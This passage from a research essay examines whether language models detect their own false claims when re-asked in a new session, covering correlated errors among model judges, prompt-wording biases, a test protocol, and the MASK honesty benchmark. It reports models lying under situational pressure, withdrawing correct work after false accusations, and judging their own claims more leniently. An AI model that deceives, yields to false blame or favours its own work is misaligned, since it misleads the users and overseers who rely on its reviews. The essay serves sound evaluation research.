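*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong, using data from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

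Models from the same company agreed more often on these leaderboards. But more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Part of the agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong options mislead both people and models more than others do. If the answer key had a mistake, two models that both answered correctly would also appear to share an error.

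Tan and colleagues report a much lower figure, with Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeating only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors made by Qwen2.5 14B. Their percentage includes questions that Llama answered correctly, which Kim, Garg and colleagues left out, so the two results need not conflict. If a second model is wrong on a quarter of the questions the first model got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it repeats only 15% of the first model's errors. A second model can therefore catch many errors, even though it offers little protection on the questions that both get wrong.

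Shared errors also make agreement among several judges less convincing. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 that they err on exactly the same items, their votes carry about as much information as

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their error correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

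Newer models also tend to make errors on the same cases. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, which makes their three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

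A more varied panel isn't necessarily more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models, including these three, with five weaker open models, the effective number of votes rose to 3.8. But the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that separates a reviewer's ability from its difference. If two models accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then

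chance that both accept it = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, they would both accept 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within model families by one method, they both accept 9.8%. Replacing the second model with one from another family that has the same error rate lowers this to 8.2%, using the study's average correlation of 0.26 between families. Choosing a second model that accepts only 10% of false claims lowers it to 6.3%, even if the correlation stays at 0.36.

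Switching to a model from a different family had an even smaller measured benefit. Across 15 open models, one method found that pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another method, the share rose from 8.4% within families to 8.9% across them. Gorbett and colleagues took these verdicts from classifiers trained on the models' internal states, not from the models' replies, so the exact rates may differ when models are re-asked.

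Some evidence suggests that a different model can help even if it isn't more capable. Tan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5 7B on science questions. A classifier that used Qwen's own internal state had an AUROC of 0.825, and one that used the state of a smaller Llama model scored slightly worse, at 0.813. Combining the two raised the score to 0.845, so the smaller model's state added information that Qwen's lacked. Larger models helped more. A classifier that used only the state of Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874, and one that used Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.869, even though that model is from the same family as Qwen2.5 7B.

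## A controlled version of the test and what each result supports

A model that rejects its own false claim in a new session may have seen the error, or it may reject half of everything it reads. One rejection rate can't separate these possibilities, so a tester needs other rates to compare it with. This protocol provides them:

1. Collect claims the model has made, and use a reliable source to establish which are true.
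2. Include true claims as well as false ones.
3. Ask about each claim in its original session and in a new one.
4. Add another model's false answers to the same questions.
5. Reword some of the claims and ask about them again.
6. Ask about every claim several times.
7. Use the same neutral question throughout.

### The answer key and the true claims

If the answer key is wrong, a correct rejection is counted as a mistake. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, asked six current models whether short programs met their written requirements. For one collection of programs, the published tests contained checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded had passed. Farrag replaced the tests and removed the programs that failed. The models still rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct.

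Many of those rejections were right. After Farrag examined the disputed programs and corrected the labels, the false rejection rate fell to 3.7%. That figure may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for faults mainly in programs that a model had rejected and could have missed faults in the accepted ones.

How often the model rejects true claims shows how readily it rejects claims in general. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a judge's *sensitivity*, how well it tells sound work from flawed work, from its *criterion*, how much evidence of a problem it needs before it rejects something. A judge with a lower criterion catches more errors only because it rejects more work overall, both sound and flawed.

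In the experiment, five models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations came with an account of how carefully an assistant had supposedly checked them. The models caught 99.3% of the bad recommendations when there was no such account and all of them when the account was most elaborate. But one model's rejections of good recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. A test with only bad recommendations would have made that model look like an excellent judge. The two Claude Opus models barely changed.

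The true claims should come from the same model and the same kinds of question as the false ones. Otherwise, the model could score well by telling the kinds of question apart, without judging whether the claims are true, as it could have in Zyskind's larger comparison.

### Two sessions and another model's mistakes

Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 about its false factors only in a new session. It might also have rejected them if asked in the original conversation. Asking in both places shows whether a new session is necessary or asking is enough. The tester should ask each question in a separate copy of the original conversation, so that the model's answer about one claim can't influence the next.

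The test should include true claims in both sessions because earlier conversation can change how readily a model reports an error. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three open models look for errors in correct solutions to mathematics problems. When the session contained a finished check and repair of a different solution, the models reported false errors 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points less often than when it contained an unrelated exchange of the same length. They detected no improvement in the models' ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

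The unrelated exchange made almost no difference to two of the models. A tester can use the same control by adding an unrelated conversation to some of the new sessions. If the rejection rate stays high in those sessions, the length of the original session did not cause the low rate there.

Matched false claims from the other model make it possible to distinguish the model's leniency towards its own claims from poor judging in general. Rewording some claims from both sets, while keeping them false, shows whether familiar phrasing made the model more lenient.

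### How the question changes the answer

The prompt "Find the error" implies that there is one. Asking for more than a verdict can also suggest an error. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that models rejected more correct programs when they also had to explain any fault and fix it. Farrag calculated that the average share of correct programs rejected in that study rose from 41.9% to 60.7%, though some of the labels were wrong. When Farrag repeated the test with newer models, the share was 10.6% for a verdict alone, 14.0% when the prompt also asked for an explanation, and 16.0% when it asked for a fix as well. With corrected labels, asking for both raised it from 3.7% to 5.9%.

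The fuller request hardly improved detection in Farrag's experiment, because the models already caught about 99% of the faulty programs. A tester should therefore record the verdict before asking for reasons. The model can still work through the claim before giving its verdict, as long as the prompt doesn't ask it to describe a fault.

A more pointed question can improve detection or just make the model more suspicious. *Critical or Compliant?* compares three prompts for finding omissions in written reasoning:

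| Prompt | Omissions found | Sound reasoning wrongly faulted |
|---|---|---|
| General | 31% | 20% |
| Based on a list of error types | 79% | 20% |
| Aimed at omissions | 90% | 50% |

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), giving the model a list of error types helped it find more omissions without making it fault sound reasoning more often. With the prompt aimed at omissions, it found a few more but raised many more false alarms. A neutral question may therefore miss errors that the model could find with a list of error types.

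Yes-or-no questions can also change the result. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts, sometimes offering two named options and sometimes asking whether the first option was right. On the English texts, GPT-4o chose the first option 63% of the time when it saw both options, but 37% when it answered yes or no.

Braun's counts look more like a tendency to reject the statement in the question than a tendency to answer "no" whatever it means, as Braun concludes. When GPT-4o was asked whether it *disagreed* with the first option, a "no" meant accepting that option, yet it did so only 43% of the time. All five models accepted the first option less often under both wordings than when they saw two options. Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish, and Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed the opposite tendency in ChatGPT,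 so testers can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

Testers can reasonably ask, "Is this statement true or false, or can't you tell?", swapping the order of "true" and "false" half the time. The third option allows for uncertainty, and testers should count those answers separately from rejections. The rest of the prompt must also be neutral. One prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells the model not to assume an answer is right or wrong, but first tells it to be a "strict, skeptical, and meticulous critic".

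In the original session, the question should not sound like a complaint. As *Certainty robustness* (2026) points out, "Are you sure?" can make a model abandon a right answer as well as a wrong one. An accusation can do more damage. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) falsely blamed AI agents for problems after the agents completed a task correctly or took over correct work. Although the agents couldn't check the accusation themselves, the worst of the 14 models damaged the work in 60% of runs. A model that withdraws a claim after such an accusation may be yielding to the user without having found an error.

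Asking the same question several times reduces the influence of chance. Farrag took one answer per prompt from each model. Of 2,537 pairs of verdicts on correct programs, 158 changed from acceptance to rejection when the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix, but 22 changed from rejection to acceptance. Mazaheri and Mazaheri took eight answers about each solution under each of five wordings. This can show a small change in how often a model rejects something even when its most likely answer stays the same. Eight answers about one claim are still evidence about only that claim, so repetition can't replace a large collection of claims.

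### An invented example

Suppose that a tester follows this protocol and gets these invented results:

| Claims | Rejected in the original session | Rejected in a new session |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own false claims | 10% | 50% |
| The model's own true claims | 2% | 12% |
| Another model's matched false claims | not asked | 58% |

The context effect is the increase in rejections of the model's own false claims:

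50 − 10 = 40 points

The model also rejected more of its own true claims in the new session, where there was no error to find. This increase estimates its greater general readiness to reject:

12 − 2 = 10 points

Subtracting it leaves the part of the context effect that is specific to false claims:

40 − 10 = 30 points

The gap between false and true claims also grew by the same 30 points, from 8 in the original session to 38 in the new one. So the model became better at separating false claims from true ones, not just more suspicious.

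The other model's claims give an estimate of leniency towards the model's own work:

58 − 50 = 8 points

In the new session, the model still endorsed 50% of its own false claims, compared with 42% of the other model's. If the two sets are well matched, the model would have endorsed about 42% whichever model had made them, and leniency accounts for the other 8 points, which are not part of the 40.

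### What the subtractions assume

Subtracting 10 from 40 assumes that when the model rejects claims more readily, its rejection rate rises by the same number of points for true and false claims. This would be roughly right if the extra rejections in the new session were random. But the model will probably start by rejecting claims it was already less confident in, and those are more likely to be false.

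Sensitivity, which Chen, Zheng and colleagues write as *d*′, allows for this:

*d*′ = *z*(share of false claims rejected) − *z*(share of true claims rejected)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(10%) is about −1.28. In the invented example, *d*′ rises from 0.77 in the original session to 1.17 in the new one, so the model still got better at telling true claims from false ones.

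The improvement is smaller on this measure, though. If *d*′ had stayed at 0.77 while rejections of true claims rose from 2% to 12%, rejections of false claims would have risen from 10% to about 34%. Greater readiness to reject would then account for 24 of the 40 points, and better detection for 16. The tester can be fairly confident that detection improved, but the 30-point figure depends on the simpler assumption.

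The 40 points also don't show whether losing the original question and reasoning helped the model more than seeing the claim in a user's turn.

The estimate of leniency depends on how well the tester matches the claims. A model's own errors may be harder for it to see because it has already reached the same wrong answers. To control for this, the tester can use only cases where the other model gave the same wrong answer. With short claims, this may leave two nearly identical sentences, such as "13 is a factor of 9677", which give the model almost no basis for favoring its own. The comparison works better with longer claims that include reasons.

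The example also lacks the other model's *true* claims. If the model rejected 20% of those, compared with 12% of its own true claims, it would simply be 8 percentage points more likely to reject the other model's text. The 8 points would then not be evidence of how well it sees errors in its own work.

Small samples make the leniency figure even less certain. With 200 claims in each group, treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the 8 points runs from about −2 to 18, so the true figure could be zero. The interval for the 30 points runs from roughly 20 to 40. Because the other model's claims answer the same questions, the tester can get a more precise estimate by calculating the difference on each question before averaging, as Roytburg and colleagues do.

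### Reading the two answers together

Each false claim has a verdict from the original session and another from the new one, which gives four possible outcomes:

| Original session | New session | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses | Rejects | The model could see the error on review, but something about the original session prevented it |
| Rejects | Rejects | The model could see the error whenever someone asked, but had not checked or had not used what it found |
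| Endorses | Endorses | The model may not know the answer, may be firmly mistaken or may favour its own claim |
| Rejects | Endorses | The model may have lost necessary context, given way to a challenge or changed its answer by chance |

The tester needs the verdicts on each claim, not just the overall rates, to count these outcomes. In the invented example, the model rejected 10% of its false claims in the original session and 50% in the new one. It therefore switched from endorsing to rejecting between 40% and 50% of them, depending on how many of the first 10% it also rejected in the new session.

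When a model endorses a false claim both times, the other controls help explain why. Answers of "can't tell", or verdicts that vary between repetitions, suggest ignorance. If the model consistently endorses the same false claim when it comes from another model and when it is reworded, the model is probably firmly mistaken. Self-preference is more likely if the model accepts its own version but rejects an equally false one from another source. Two endorsements don't prove that the model is sincere, though, because a lying model could repeat the lie in every session.

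### Why a later rejection doesn't prove a lie

When a model rejects its own claim in a new session, it shows that it can reject the claim when asked to review it. To call the original claim a lie, the tester would also need evidence that the model believed the claim was false when it made it and meant to mislead.

One reason for doubt is that checking an answer is often easier than producing it. GPT-4 could rule out 13 as a factor of 9677 in a new session, but it may not have worked out whether 13 was a factor before it wrote the number down. The model may also reject a claim, even a false one, for a bad reason. If the claim depended on a list of flights or on something the user had said earlier, the model could reject it because the new session lacks that information.

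A model's apparent beliefs can also change with the context. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) used a system prompt to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then said it was Qwen, and the researchers found it very difficult to make it say otherwise. The effect was weaker when they told it only to *pretend* to be Qwen. They argue that the original prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, a different answer in a new session without that prompt would reflect a different belief and would not show that Gemini had lied.

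Re-asking can't provide evidence from the moment the model made its claim. That has to come from another source, such as the model's written reasoning or its internal states. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports on 29 errors by a small model, Minerva-7B. In 25 of them, the true answer was readable in the model's internal state while it stated the falsehood. This evidence is closer to the original claim than a re-asked answer, but it covers only a few errors by one model. As Agolli's distinction suggests, the model may also contain information without using it to reach its answer.

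The same experiment suggests that a prompt's wording can lead a model to make some false statements. The prompts presented the same falsehoods in five ways, and the model made 18 errors when the prompt took the falsehood for granted, but only one to four with each of the other wordings. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) likewise reports that routine requests suppress corrections that models can make. One of its test prompts asks why Bitcoin passed $200,000 in 2024, which it did not. A model that answers such a question may be doing the task as given, without trying to deceive anyone.

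A model may knowingly say something false without intending to deceive. Smith and colleagues therefore treat known falsehood as a wider category than strategic deception, which also involves trying to create a false belief to achieve something. To look for intent, they suggest changing the circumstances and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. For example, a tester could remove the benefit of the false claim or make the listener openly sceptical. Re-asking changes neither, so on its own it provides almost no evidence about concealment.

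### Comparison with MASK

The MASK benchmark gives a model a reason to lie, which re-asking alone does not. Ren and colleagues put the model in a situation where the truth would be inconvenient, such as writing publicity for an organisation with something to hide. They counted a claim as a lie if it contradicted the answers the model gave consistently to neutral questions.

Among ten well-known models from 2024 and early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Larger models were more accurate in their neutral answers but no more honest under pressure, which a test of accuracy alone would not have shown.

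MASK and fresh-context re-asking both compare two answers from the same model. MASK tests whether a statement contradicts the model's neutral answer, even if the neutral answer is wrong. Re-asking tests whether the model can detect the error in a claim that the tester knows is false. The original conversation need not have given the model a reason to lie.

Ren and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o would say it had lied. After its answers, they asked a follow-up question meant to remove the pressure to lie, for example by releasing it from its role. Its replies matched their labels of whether it had lied in 83.6% of cases. A model can therefore retract a false statement in the same conversation if the prompt removes that pressure. A new session may be less necessary for statements made under pressure than for ordinary mistakes.

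Intent is also hard to judge in MASK, because a model may treat the situation as fiction. In one prompt, a model playing a secret service agent has to tell the President whether some classified documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included stage directions about its posture and steady voice. Smith and colleagues doubt that it was trying to deceive anyone, although MASK would count the reply as dishonest. Most of the models they asked considered many MASK prompts much less realistic than prompts from real users.

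Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard defines honesty as the share of responses that are not lies. This includes evasive answers and cases where the model has no consistent belief, which together made up about 25–35% of responses. A model that lies in 40% of cases, is honest in 30%, and evades or has no belief in the other 30% would get an honesty score of 60%. But it would have lied in 40 of the 70 cases, or 57%, where it had a clear belief and made a clear statement. The highest scores are about 96%, so those models lied in only about 4% of responses, and their share of lies is low however the other answers are counted.

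A tester could combine the two methods by asking the same question with and without a reason to give a false answer, then re-asking about any false claim in a new session. If the model made the false claim only when it had a reason to, and reliably rejected it in the new session, the evidence that it lied would be much stronger than either test could provide alone.

### Whether unnoticed leniency is dishonest

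In the invented example, the model's 8 points of leniency might come from a bias that it never detects. One view is that this is still a failure of intellectual honesty, which requires saying what one believes and also applying the same standard to one's own work as to anyone else's. A scientist who checks rivals' data more strictly than her own falls short of that standard even if she sincerely thinks she is being fair. People rarely notice such biases in themselves, so excusing every unnoticed bias would excuse most of the failures that the idea of intellectual honesty is meant to cover. Khullar and colleagues compare self-attribution bias to people's tendency to remember their own choices too favourably, which also requires no intention to deceive.

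This view also fits the needs of people who rely on a model's reviews. They need the model to catch errors as reliably in its own work as in others', and a sincere but biased review can mislead them as much as an insincere one. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* similarly treats intellectual virtues as matters of reliable behaviour.

The opposing view is that a model is honest when it says what it believes, so a judge that reports its actual verdict is honest even if familiar wording influenced that verdict. Calling the bias dishonest would blur the distinction between lying and being wrong, which MASK was designed to draw. It could also lead developers to the wrong remedy, since training a model to report its beliefs more faithfully won't help if the bias has already shaped those beliefs.

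In a new session, the model has no indication that a claim is its own, so it can't choose to judge that claim more strictly. A tester can detect the bias only by comparing hundreds of verdicts, any one of which might be a reasonable mistake. It seems harsh to call a verdict dishonest when neither the model nor an observer could identify it as biased.

The second view is more convincing for unlabelled claims in a new session, where the leniency is better described as a flaw in judgement. The first view is stronger in the original session, where the model can see that the work is its own and could at least say that its review is not independent. It is stronger still once someone has told the model about its measured bias, because ignorance no longer excuses the model if it endorses its own work without mentioning that bias.
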